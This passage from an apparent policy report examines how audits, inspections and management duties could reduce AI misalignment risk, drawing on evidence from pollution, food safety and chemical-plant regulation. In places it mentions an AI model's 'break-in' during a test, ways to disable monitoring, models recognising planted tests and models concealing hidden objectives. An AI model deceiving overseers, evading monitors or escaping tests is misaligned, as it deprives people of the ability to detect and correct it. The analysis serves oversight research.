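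Some other ratings have a similar limit. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* awards a point for explaining how a company acquires its training data, using the company's own documentation as evidence. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to assessing conduct. It grades companies in six domains, including current harms and governance as well as frameworks, and no company scored above a C+ in its December 2025 edition. But it relies on public information and a survey that companies fill in, so a failure that a company has kept quiet or not noticed is unlikely to affect its grade.

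METR has gone further by working inside companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The report gives no simple grade, so it is less convenient than a league table. Participation is also voluntary, so a company with something to hide can stay out, though the public may be able to infer something from its absence.

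### What internal auditors can and cannot judge

Internal auditors, who report to the board, can judge only what they are allowed to see. Gomez and colleagues divide the information auditors might use into four kinds: structural (policies and organization charts), procedural (internal reports and the design of controls), operational (staff interviews, incident records and internal test results), and technical (logs, code and model evaluations).

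An audit limited to the first two kinds can confirm only that the paperwork is in order. For the contractors' chats, it would have found a policy requiring filters and a sound description of how they worked. An auditor would have needed operational or technical information, such as the logs of a few contractors' conversations, to see that the filters were off.

Internal audit seems to be rare at AI developers. Seven of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero for it. Developers buy outside assurance, mostly model tests and security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that it covers whether developers follow their safety frameworks.

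Even with full access, an auditor cannot judge whether a model is aligned if the company's best researchers cannot. The auditor may confirm that the researchers ran every test they had promised, on the right version of the model. A board that mistakes this for confirmation that the model is aligned would be worse off than one with no audit.

Gomez and colleagues also mention that independence is hard to preserve in practice at fast-moving companies led by their founders. They suggest combining a chief audit executive inside the company with outside specialists, who can be franker because their careers do not depend on the company. The most sensitive information, such as the details of security flaws, could then stay with the internal staff.

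### Checks that reach practice

An inspector can start to check how a company behaves by sampling its past decisions. Suppose a developer promised a safety review before every large training run but skipped it for 10% of them. A random sample of 20 runs would include at least one skipped review about 88% of the time. If the developer skipped only 1%, the chance would fall to about 18%. Sampling is therefore better at finding widespread neglect than rare failures, even though a single unreviewed run might be the one that matters.

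The inspector has to draw the sample from a list that the safety team did not compile. The data centre's logs are a better starting point than the review files, because a run that bypassed review may be missing from those files but will have used chips. An inspector can examine every decision to release a major model, because there are few of them.

An inspector can also trace a single incident by asking for every message, alert and decision connected with it. For the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the inspector could ask whether any monitor covered the test, whether it raised an alert, who was supposed to read the transcript and why the first search missed it. One case shows how the parts of the organization connect, which a set of separate policies does not, but it cannot establish how often such incidents happen.

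Confidential interviews can uncover things that were never written down. The inspector should choose whom to interview, because managers will suggest their most presentable colleagues, and should include engineers outside the safety team. Staff will speak freely only if they believe they are allowed to, so a regulator should require the company to confirm this in writing beforehand. Written questions are also useful, because a written answer is harder to disown than a remark in a meeting. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received answers to more than two dozen questions and saw five passages of Anthropic's report that were concealed in the public version.

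Unannounced drills test whether a procedure works when people do not know they are being watched. An inspector could insert a fake transcript in which an agent sabotages its task, then time how long the transcript takes to reach someone with the power to stop the agent. The transcript should pass through the whole system. If a first filter catches 90% of such cases and a second passes on 40% of those, researchers see only 36%, so testing the first filter alone would greatly overstate how many cases reach them.

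Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publication, adding a note to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring rather than the full system. A METR staff member has since tested the monitoring too. According to Mowshowitz, the August report describes several new weaknesses that this tester found, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. That is only mildly reassuring, since Anthropic already knew of some simple ways to disable the monitoring.

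If drills are too frequent, staff may assume that a real alert is another exercise. Models may also learn to recognize planted cases, as they recognize other tests, although drills that test the human part of the process mostly avoid this problem.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All these checks require an inspector who is willing to report bad news. If the company selects and pays the inspector, the inspector may lose next year's contract for writing a harsh report. Two California bills introduced in 2025 approached this problem differently.

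Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed that private verifiers certify AI models. In the bill's early form, the attorney general would approve the verifiers, which would set standards, and developers could apply for certification voluntarily. Certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The idea is attractive because specialist bodies can update their standards much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But developers would choose their verifier, and a certificate would help in court even if the verifier was lenient, so verifiers might compete by being lenient. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a verifier that lost its independence, but this would probably happen only after a scandal.

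Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence, and creating a public channel for reporting their misconduct. A register would help exclude people without relevant skills and make a bad reputation harder to escape, but it would not change who pays the auditors. Illinois's compulsory audits will have the same weakness if developers hire their own auditors.

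Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's, and specified that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also named Accenture, a commercial partner, as an evaluator. A firm of Accenture's size hardly depends on one partner, but a stricter rule would probably exclude it.

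An evaluator that takes no payment still depends on the company for permission to return, and its staff may hope to work there one day. A legal right of access would remove the first problem, and a waiting period before evaluators can join the company would reduce the second.

The best evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Auditors in this group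 were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. Its audits were also easy to recheck, because a second auditor could measure the same chimney. Nobody can recheck a judgment that a model is aligned by repeating a measurement, and few organizations are qualified to make that judgment, so there is little room to assign auditors at random. But a second inspector can recheck whether a promised review took place, whether a filter was running, and how long a warning went unanswered. A state could fund those checks with a levy on developers and choose the inspectors itself.

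## What mandated management achieved in other industries

Confirming that a promised review took place is useful only if such reviews reduce harm. AI laws are too new to have produced evidence on this. But since about 1990, American regulators have required factories, food plants and chemical works to analyse their own hazards, and figures are available on the pollution, bacteria and damage that followed.

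*Building Better Compliance*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes effective regulation as three steps: the regulator adopts and enforces a rule, firms change their behaviour, and conditions improve. Counts of inspections and fines measure only the first step, and an improvement in conditions does not prove that the rule caused it. American air, for example, has become much cleaner over fifty years, partly because polluting industries moved to countries with cheaper labour. A convincing study therefore has to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

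### Pollution planning

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and develop goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws prescribed neither the goals nor the methods. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, estimated their effect with data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some in these states and some elsewhere. The basic idea is to subtract one change from another:

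effect of the law = change at plants with the law − change at plants without it

If plants under the law cut their releases from 100 units to 50 while other plants cut theirs from 100 to 65, the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 15 units rather than 50.

Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, which suggests that the planning changed how they worked. In later summaries of the study, Cary Coglianese puts the difference in releases at about 30% and says it faded after roughly six years. The fading matters little if these plants kept their improved processes while others caught up, but it is more worrying if they made the cheap changes first and then treated each new plan as a formality.

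The 14 states were not a random sample. A state that passes such a law may also have stricter inspectors or more active environmental groups, and these could account for some of the difference.

Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, followed 7,157 plants that reported their releases every year from 1988 to 2003. Average releases were more than 39% lower after a state adopted a pollution prevention programme than before. After accounting for lasting differences between plants and for trends that affected all of them, Bui estimated that the programmes themselves reduced releases by only about 12%.

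The 12% is an average of about 24% in states that adopted a programme early and 5% in states that did so late. The early states offered more technical assistance, which may partly explain the difference. Technical assistance and educational outreach reduced releases more than any other kind of programme. Penalties for failing to report were mostly ineffective, except for substances that regulators could easily monitor. The programmes Bui studied also included grants, awards and filing fees, so the study does not directly test a duty to plan. The results do suggest that many plants were willing to pollute less once somebody showed them how.

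Both studies rely on plants' own reports to a federal register, most of which regulators could not check. Bui found that filing fees were associated with higher reported releases, perhaps because plants reported more honestly rather than because they polluted more. Reports can also overstate a decline in pollution, because a plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. A plant whose use drops just below the threshold appears to have stopped releasing the chemical altogether. Bennear later estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

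Massachusetts is the most often cited success. Coglianese and Lazer report the state's claim that its planning law was at least partly responsible for a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999 and an 87% fall in toxic emissions. But many other New England states also did better than the national average without comparable laws. The law probably helped, since Bennear found an effect across 14 states, but it cannot explain most of the 87% fall.

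### Food safety

The main management rule for food is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. A plant lists what could contaminate its product at each stage, from the arrival of raw materials onwards. It then identifies the critical control points, the stages where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature for cooking. The plant decides how often to check the temperature, what to do with a batch that falls short, and how to prevent a repeat. Inspectors can read the plan and the records.

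The US Department of Agriculture measured Salmonella in meat and poultry before and after it introduced HACCP. According to Coglianese and Lazer, Salmonella prevalence fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Contamination is close to the actual harm, and the measurements did not depend on what the plants reported.

However, the department had no control group. The same rule also set maximum Salmonella rates for raw meat and poultry, and the department tested products against them. Plants could have cleaned up mainly because they expected to fail the tests, in which case the performance standard caused much of the improvement usually credited to planning.

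Effects on human health are even harder to establish. The combined incidence of seven bacterial infections that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001, a period that began before the rule took effect. In 2011 the CDC reported that Salmonella infections had not declined in 15 years, although infections with a dangerous strain of *E. coli* had fallen by nearly half. People also catch Salmonella from eggs, vegetables and pets, so meat plants may have improved without much effect on the total.

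The plants' paperwork was poor. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations of the HACCP rules in 44 of them. In 42 the hazard analysis, on which the rest of the system depends, was incomplete. That is too many plants to blame on a few bad firms, although the 47 were less than 1% of all plants, and the rate would exaggerate the problem if the department chose plants it already had doubts about.

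These faults survived even though the department had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw. The inspectors could judge whether a plant was following its plan but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The department also had no uniform criteria for recognizing repeated violations, which are harder to identify when every plant has its own plan.

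Seafood inspectors saw less, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could visit each processor only once a year and examined a single product line. The line was idle in about half of these visits, so the inspector could check only the documents. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it, but the FDA found that sanitary practices had improved.

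Salmonella thus fell even though most of the closely examined plants had deficient plans. Perhaps an incomplete analysis was enough to make managers deal with the most obvious hazards, or perhaps the Salmonella limits caused most of the decline. In either case, the quality of the plans was a poor guide to the amount of harm, and a regulator who had looked only at the plans would have concluded that the policy had failed.

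### Chemical plants

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) responded in 1992 with a rule requiring firms that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to study what could go wrong in each process, write procedures to prevent it and ensure staff follow them. The Environmental Protection Agency later added a similar rule that covers more than 15,000 facilities.

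Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that these rules improved safety practices, and say that both companies and unions supported them. The figures are weaker evidence. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but half of that period came before OSHA's rule, and the Environmental Protection Agency did not finalise its own until 1996. Major chemical accidents are also so rare that one or two explosions can noticeably change a decade's total.

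One such explosion occurred in March 2005 at BP's refinery in Texas City, which was subject to OSHA's rule. It killed 15 people and injured about 180. The type of equipment that released the vapour had been involved in eight serious incidents in the previous decade, which the site had not effectively reported or investigated. A hazard review of the unit in 2003 missed earlier incidents that could have ended in catastrophe. Outside audits in 2003 and 2004 criticised how the site investigated incidents. The refinery had therefore done the analysis and the audits, but managers did not act in time on the weakness the auditors found.

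The US Chemical Safety Board later found that the site's improving rate of ordinary injuries, such as falls and cuts, had given BP a misleading picture of the danger. Falls and explosions have largely different causes. A single accident does not prove that the rule failed overall, since nobody can count the explosions it prevented.

### How documents take the place of safety

The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered an influential explanation of why firms adopt safety or fairness procedures that change little. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she studied how employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without clearly defining what compliance required. Employers created equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and other visible structures to signal attention to the law. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures from firm to firm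 as good practice. According to Edelman's later work, courts came to accept the structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so organizations helped define what the law required of them.

This account can hold even if nobody is cynical. A personnel manager may sincerely believe in a grievance procedure that employees are afraid to use. Edelman does not argue that such structures are always ineffective.

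Some structures work much better than others. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined 708 private American employers between 1971 and 2002 to see which measures brought more women and black people into management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers had the least effect. Measures that made specific people responsible for results, such as a committee, a dedicated staff member or a plan with goals, had the broadest effects, and employers that had them also got more out of training. These are correlations over time, and a committed employer may have adopted both a committee and other changes that the study did not capture. The result still suggests that laws assigning responsibility to a named person would work better than laws that mainly produce training sessions.

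The safety researchers Rae and Provan (2019) draw a similar distinction in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They use "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing risk assessments, and "the safety of work" for the prevention of injury. Safety work may help prevent injury, but it also reassures customers, regulators and the organization itself. Because it is very hard to demonstrate that nobody will get hurt, evidence that safety work took place tends to take the place of evidence of safety.

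Rae and Provan think that even ineffective safety work may be necessary, because an organization that could not convince others it was doing enough would have to stop operating. Such work is therefore hard to abolish, and a firm may be reluctant to find out whether a procedure is useful if it already satisfies everyone who asks about it.

*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety staff concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on work that demonstrates safety to others. Safety staff had difficulty doing anything about physical hazards within their organizations. Many could not state the objective of a task they were doing, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. A study of this kind describes a few workplaces closely, so it cannot establish how common the pattern is. But it identifies a danger for any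 law that increases a safety team's reporting duties without increasing its authority.

Documents can also make things worse by allowing dangerous work to start. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022) describes written plans and risk assessments as "enabling devices" when they allow work to begin. Suppose a contract forbids drilling until the contractor submits a risk assessment. Once the contractor does so, drilling can start and people may assume somebody has dealt with the risks, even if the site is as dangerous as before.

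American law requires companies that drill for oil offshore to plan for a major spill. The federal regulator approved BP's 2009 plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which listed walruses among the animals that might need protection, although no walruses live there, and named as a contact a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a leak that lasted 87 days. BP had claimed in the plan that it could recover almost 500,000 barrels of oil a day, roughly eight times the peak rate of the leak, but skimming vessels collected only about 3% of the oil.

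A congressional committee then compared BP's plan with those of four other large oil companies and found them nearly identical. Three of the others also mentioned walruses, which suggests that neither the companies nor the regulator had read the plans with any intention of using them. Since all five companies had received approval for much the same text, none of them had much reason to pay for a better plan.

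The sociologist Lee Clarke had already called such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Clarke argued that organizations produce them for disasters they have little experience with, and that their main function is to persuade others that the danger is under control. If a plan is worthless, people find out only when the disaster happens.

Audits should expose worthless plans earlier, but auditors often examine the same documents. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) analysed 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what auditors should have noticed or done. The failures included misjudging how serious a threat was, allowing known problems to get worse, and concentrating on paperwork instead of operations. Some audits had "failed silently", missing a threat while praising the organization's performance.

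This study includes only cases that ended in an accident, so it cannot show how often audits succeed. Investigators also know what went wrong, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

A related study, *Audit Masquerade* (2024), avoids this problem by looking at what audits led organizations to change, whether or not an accident followed. It examined 327 corrective actions and found a weak connection between audits and improvements in physical safety, which Hutchinson discussed in an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work. This is unsurprising given the incentives. A manager can replace an outdated form and close the finding the same afternoon, whereas rebuilding a dangerous walkway costs money and interrupts production. An auditor judged by the number of closed findings will also prefer problems that are quick to fix.

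### Why some firms follow through

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) is the best-known study of when companies keep their promises to self-regulate. It covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to look for their own violations and disclose them. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they only wanted to end the threat. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep it.

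The last result casts doubt on the idea of reforming bad firms by making them promise to improve. The study does not prove that close inspection caused the better conduct, because regulators decide whom to inspect and facilities decide whether to make a commitment. But other evidence indicates that inspection itself matters. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces randomly selected for state safety inspections with similar workplaces that were not selected. In the years after an inspection, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The random selection makes this one of the most reliable results in the field, although the inspectors enforced ordinary safety rules as well as duties to plan.

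The effect of mandated management also seems to depend on what inspectors check. Since 1991, California has required employers to have an injury prevention programme that includes finding and correcting hazards, training workers and investigating accidents. Mendeloff and colleagues (2012) evaluated this rule for the RAND Corporation. Inspectors found violations in about a quarter of their visits, but mostly penalised employers only for lacking a proper written programme, with an average fine of about $150. In about 5% of visits, they cited employers for failing to carry out specific duties, such as training workers or correcting hazards. Injury rates at those workplaces fell by more than 20% over the next two years.

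Some of that improvement may have happened anyway, if inspectors tended to visit after an unusually bad year. Even so, California had a rule that could apparently prevent injuries, and for two decades its inspectors mostly used it to check for a document. The same kind of enforcement could weaken the state's AI law.

*Compliance Management Systems* (2021), a review by Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, covers the systems firms use to identify their legal duties, assign responsibility for them, track progress and correct lapses. Firms with certain types of system have fewer violations and manage risk better, but the effects appear rather modest. Coglianese and Nash conclude that compliance in a large organization also depends on its culture, its information technology and its managers' attitudes. They say the value of making such systems compulsory still needs research.

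Newer evidence is slightly more favourable. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied American workplaces certified under an international standard for safety management. After adjusting for the fact that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, they found that certification was followed by about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses. However, these workplaces had volunteered, and a mandate would mostly affect firms that had chosen not to.

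In the better studies, duties to plan and manage appear to reduce harm by roughly 10% to 30% on average. The effect is probably larger where inspectors look beyond the documents and smaller at firms that never wanted to change. A reduction of that size would be worthwhile for a fairly inexpensive kind of rule, but it is much less than one would want from the main safeguard against a catastrophe.

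### What carries over to AI developers

A meat plant can carry out a hazard analysis because scientists have already identified the main hazards and how to control them. An AI developer could draw the same kind of flow chart for a training run and mark reward design as a critical control point. It would then have to set a limit for that point, as a meat plant does when it sets a cooking temperature known to kill Salmonella. But nobody knows how small a flaw in the rewards must be to avoid teaching a model to deceive.

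The shortage of proven remedies matters just as much. Bui's most successful programmes gave plants technical help, which depends on having remedies to recommend. A plant that learned of a less toxic solvent could buy it, but a developer that learns its model is deceptive may have no remedy available. Even a remedy that seems to work may only have trained the model to hide the problem.

Food regulators could also test whether the policy was working without relying on the plants' documents. If the Department of Agriculture had been unable to measure Salmonella, it would have had to judge HACCP by the 44 plants that failed their reviews, and might have wrongly concluded that the policy was failing. AI regulators are closer to that position, but they could mistake a failing policy for a successful one, because AI companies can afford to produce excellent documents.

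The small number of AI developers makes the effect of a law even harder to detect. Bennear had 31,000 plants to compare. Suppose ten AI developers have a total of 20 serious incidents a year, and a law reduces that number by 12%, the average effect in Bui's study. The law would prevent about 2.4 incidents a year, while chance alone would commonly move the total up or down by four or five (√20 ≈ 4.5). Regulators would need about 25 years of data from before the law and 25 from after it to distinguish the effect from chance by the usual statistical standard. If the law reduced incidents by 30%, they would still need almost four years of data on each side. These estimates assume that nothing else changes, which is unlikely for AI.

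The evidence applies much better to failures in the systems around a model. Agents with internet access they do not need, filters that nobody switched on and test transcripts that nobody has read are all known hazards with known fixes, and an inspector can count them, much as in a chemical plant. The 10% to 30% range is a reasonable first guess at the effect of a management rule on such failures, but there is no comparable basis for guessing its effect on misalignment that arises in training.

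There are so few AI developers that a regulator could read every plan in less than the five years the largest meat inspection offices needed. But it would still need staff who can judge whether a plan is well designed and whether the company follows it, and those people are scarcer in AI than in food science. AI inspectors who visit between training runs would see mostly documents, as the seafood inspectors did when they arrived while the line was idle, so they should time some visits for when a large run is under way.

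The Department of Agriculture could report a change in Salmonella because it had measured the bacteria before its rule took effect. To learn whether Illinois's audits of AI developers make a difference from 2028, someone would have to count unread transcripts, missed reviews and ignored alerts during 2027 and keep the same definitions afterwards.

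## How far better organization can lower misalignment risk

Unread transcripts, missed reviews and ignored alerts come fairly late on the path from a faulty model to harm. Training first has to produce a misaligned model. Then either nobody at the company recognises the signs, or somebody does and the company uses the model anyway. Let *a* be the chance that a new model is misaligned, *m* the chance that the company misses the signs, and *i* the chance that it fails to act on signs it has recognised. Then:

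chance that the company uses a misaligned model = *a*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*i*]

The factor (1 − *m*) is there because a company can only ignore what it has noticed.

Staff, reserved computing power, deadlines for reading transcripts, and records that a later researcher can re-examine all lower *m*. A safety officer's power to delay a release, board committees, and escalation deadlines lower *i*. Protection for people who report probably lowers both, since a sign that one engineer notices but is too frightened to report is effectively missed.

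Organizational requirements can lower *a* only indirectly, through funding for alignment research and more care in training, because a committee does not change what training rewards. More careful training might have prevented the accidental penalty at Google. Since *a* multiplies everything else, cutting it by a quarter cuts the risk by a quarter, however bad the company is at detection.

### An illustrative calculation

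Suppose *a* is 0.10, *m* is 0.6 and *i* is 0.5. The chance that the company uses a misaligned model is 0.10 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.08. The table shows what happens if the company starts acting on every sign it recognises, first with the current level of detection and then with a better one.

| Share of signs missed | Company ignores half of what it recognises | Company acts on everything it recognises | Reduction |
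|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 30% | 0.065 | 0.03 | 54% |

Perfect follow-up removes a quarter of the risk when detection is poor and more than half when it is better. Better follow-up alone lowers the risk by 0.02 and better detection alone by 0.015, but together they lower it by 0.05, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. Duties to act on warnings are therefore least effective when nobody has a reliable test, which is the situation that usually motivates them. This counts against treating them as a full substitute for technical safeguards, though reducing the risk by a quarter would still be well worth doing.

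No law will produce perfect follow-up. If a law cut *i* by a fifth, to 0.4, the risk would fall from 0.08 to 0.076, or by 5%. With the better detection, the risk would fall by about 11%.

Good management can improve detection too, but only up to a point. Suppose the company misses 60% of signs because it examines 80% of the relevant behaviour and its tests recognise half of the problems there (1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). If it examined everything, it would still miss half. With perfect follow-up as well, the risk would be 0.05. The company could reduce the risk further only by finding better tests or making misalignment less likely.

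All these numbers are invented and would be hard to replace with real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all misalignment alike, which makes organizational requirements look more effective than they are. Suppose the 0.10 consists of a 0.09 chance of clumsy misalignment, whose signs the company misses 56% of the time, and a 0.01 chance of skilled deception, whose signs it misses 96% of the time. The average miss rate is still 60%, and perfect follow-up still lowers the total risk by 25%, from 0.08 to 0.06. But it lowers the risk from clumsy models by 28% and the risk from deceptive ones by only 2%. If deceptive models cause most of the serious harm, perfect follow-up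 reduces that harm by much less than 25%.

The formula also leaves out errors that everyone in the company shares. If three reviewers each miss 60% of signs and judge independently, all three will miss the same sign about 22% of the time (0.6³). If they all trust the same faulty test, they will all miss it 60% of the time, and adding a second committee that relies on that test won't help.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how such an error can develop. Engineers had openly documented erosion of the seals in its booster rockets, but the erosion looked more acceptable after each safe flight. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and were overruled. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the people who authorised the launch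 sincerely believed it was safe. A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it feels, because if each flight had a 5% chance of disaster, ten in a row would still go well about 60% of the time.

False alarms are also missing, and better detection can produce many of them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite tests of linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses will contain 100 deceptive ones and produce about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alerts will be false.

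People who receive that many false alarms stop taking them seriously. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators dealt with routine anomalies informally, because they could not treat each one as a crisis. Better detection may therefore raise *i* while it lowers *m*. In the example, the overall risk would usually still fall. If a detector brought *m* down to 0.05, the company would have to ignore about 79% of the signs it recognised before the risk returned to 0.08. But false alarms also delay harmless models, which the formula does not take into account.

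Finally, a company can cause a disaster with a model that has no aims of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that choices which look reasonable to each department may be dangerous together, for example when weak permissions give a system more access than anyone intended. The formula gives this case zero risk because *a* is zero, although better organization might help more here than anywhere else.

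### Companies that follow every procedure

Some writers see organizational failure as a main cause of AI catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are structurally prone to drift towards failure, however capable their models become. Competition makes caution look like an obstacle, and each uneventful release seems to justify the next. Warnings fail to pass between departments, and outside overseers come to rely on the company they oversee. The result is called "normalization of deviance", a term from research on the *Challenger* disaster that describes how people repeat an unsafe practice without disaster until they regard it as normal.

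If this is right, the formula understates how much organization matters, because *i* can rise from year to year without anyone deciding that it should. Safety procedures are also less reassuring in that case. Barkett and colleagues warn that a company can comply fully with its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe, and they doubt that more rules would be enough. They would change the default so that a model moves to the next stage only when somebody has produced evidence that it is safe. They want whoever can halt it to be outside the chain of managers under pressure to ship, and they want objections documented, answered in writing and escalated by a separate route.

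The evidence for drift at AI companies is suggestive at best. The paper's three historical cases all ended in disaster, so they can show how drift happens but not how often it leads to disaster. The paper acknowledges that the departures of safety researchers and changes to safety policies fit its theory but also fit a company that is learning. It sensibly proposes checking what prompts the policy changes. If they mostly follow new safety findings, the company is probably learning, whereas changes that follow a rival's moves suggest drift. The revision histories are public, so someone could run this test now.

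### False assurance

A developer with a published framework, a clean audit and a safety officer will look safer than one without them, whether or not its models are safer. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders cannot check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the inference drawn from it. Their most important example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. No number of passed tests can establish this if the model might be concealing one. They examine seven laws and other instruments, including California's SB 53, and find none under which independent verifiers have enough access to check every claim.

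The same procedures can mislead people inside the company. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes an "illusion of control" that leaves organizations exposed to catastrophe when each part sees only a fragment of the risk. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer contrast AI with construction, where even a deadly collapse does limited harm, which builders can estimate reasonably well.

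False assurance causes harm if it changes what people do. In the example, perfect follow-up lowers the risk from 0.08 to 0.06. If the public and regulators feel reassured and allow such models in a third more settings, so that the models could do a third more harm in total, the benefit disappears. Nobody has measured whether AI laws have this effect.

The objection is strong against laws that let a company present its procedures as proof of safety, but weaker against laws that keep the claims narrow. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for modest claims, such as how biased a model is. A law could require each framework to list the claims that the company's tests cannot support, starting with the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. Companies could comply at little cost, and omissions would be easy to spot.

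### Legal shelter

Procedures do more damage if they also protect a company from lawsuits. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given frontier developers this protection. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that it covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have been liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In exchange, it would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, according to BillTrack50's summary.

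OpenAI supported the bill, saying the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Gabriel Weil told Munis that developers would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Another law professor, Anat Lior, noted that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the company's state of mind.

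The critics have the better argument. For the worst disasters, this kind of liability shield would remove the incentive liability gives developers to investigate their models properly, and would make sham investigations more attractive. Illinois later enacted SB 315, which requires annual audits, and Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* describes OpenAI as increasingly open to meaningful safety legislation.

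Lawmakers can impose organizational duties without shielding companies from liability. Under ARI's blueprint, passing an examination never creates immunity or even a presumption against liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would go further by making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A court could still hear evidence about a company's procedures, but the company would have to show that they were adequate.

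### Diverted effort and smaller developers

R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53 could impose heavy compliance burdens and expose trade secrets. The main worry for misalignment is that alignment researchers will spend their time on paperwork. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* answers that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do. This is a fair reply to the complaint about compliance burdens, but if the companies already do what they claim, the law also has less benefit.

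A company can use the formula to estimate how much lost research would cancel the benefit of a duty. If a duty lowers *i* from 0.5 to 0.4 but the lost research raises *m* from 0.6 to 0.67, the risk returns to 0.08. A fairly small loss of detection would therefore cancel a moderate gain in follow-up. The best way to protect research is to ask for records that researchers need anyway, such as saved checkpoints and failed experiments, and to have other staff write the reports.

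The objection that the current laws burden small developers is weaker, because the laws mostly exempt such developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US bills often use a high training threshold, and SB 53 reserves its main organizational duties for large companies. The opposite problem, that a threshold exempts developers it should cover, is more serious. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that critics of the vetoed SB 1047 feared its fixed threshold would eventually catch routine development and miss smaller models with worrying capabilities. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend that lawmakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

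### Procedures that run at human speed

Most organizational requirements depend on people having time to read, meet and decide. ARI observes that human oversight of AI research diminishes as automation grows. If AI systems made research ten times faster, each quarterly report to a board would cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Even the blueprint's four-business-day deadline for reporting a major change would allow eight weeks' worth of work before the report was due.

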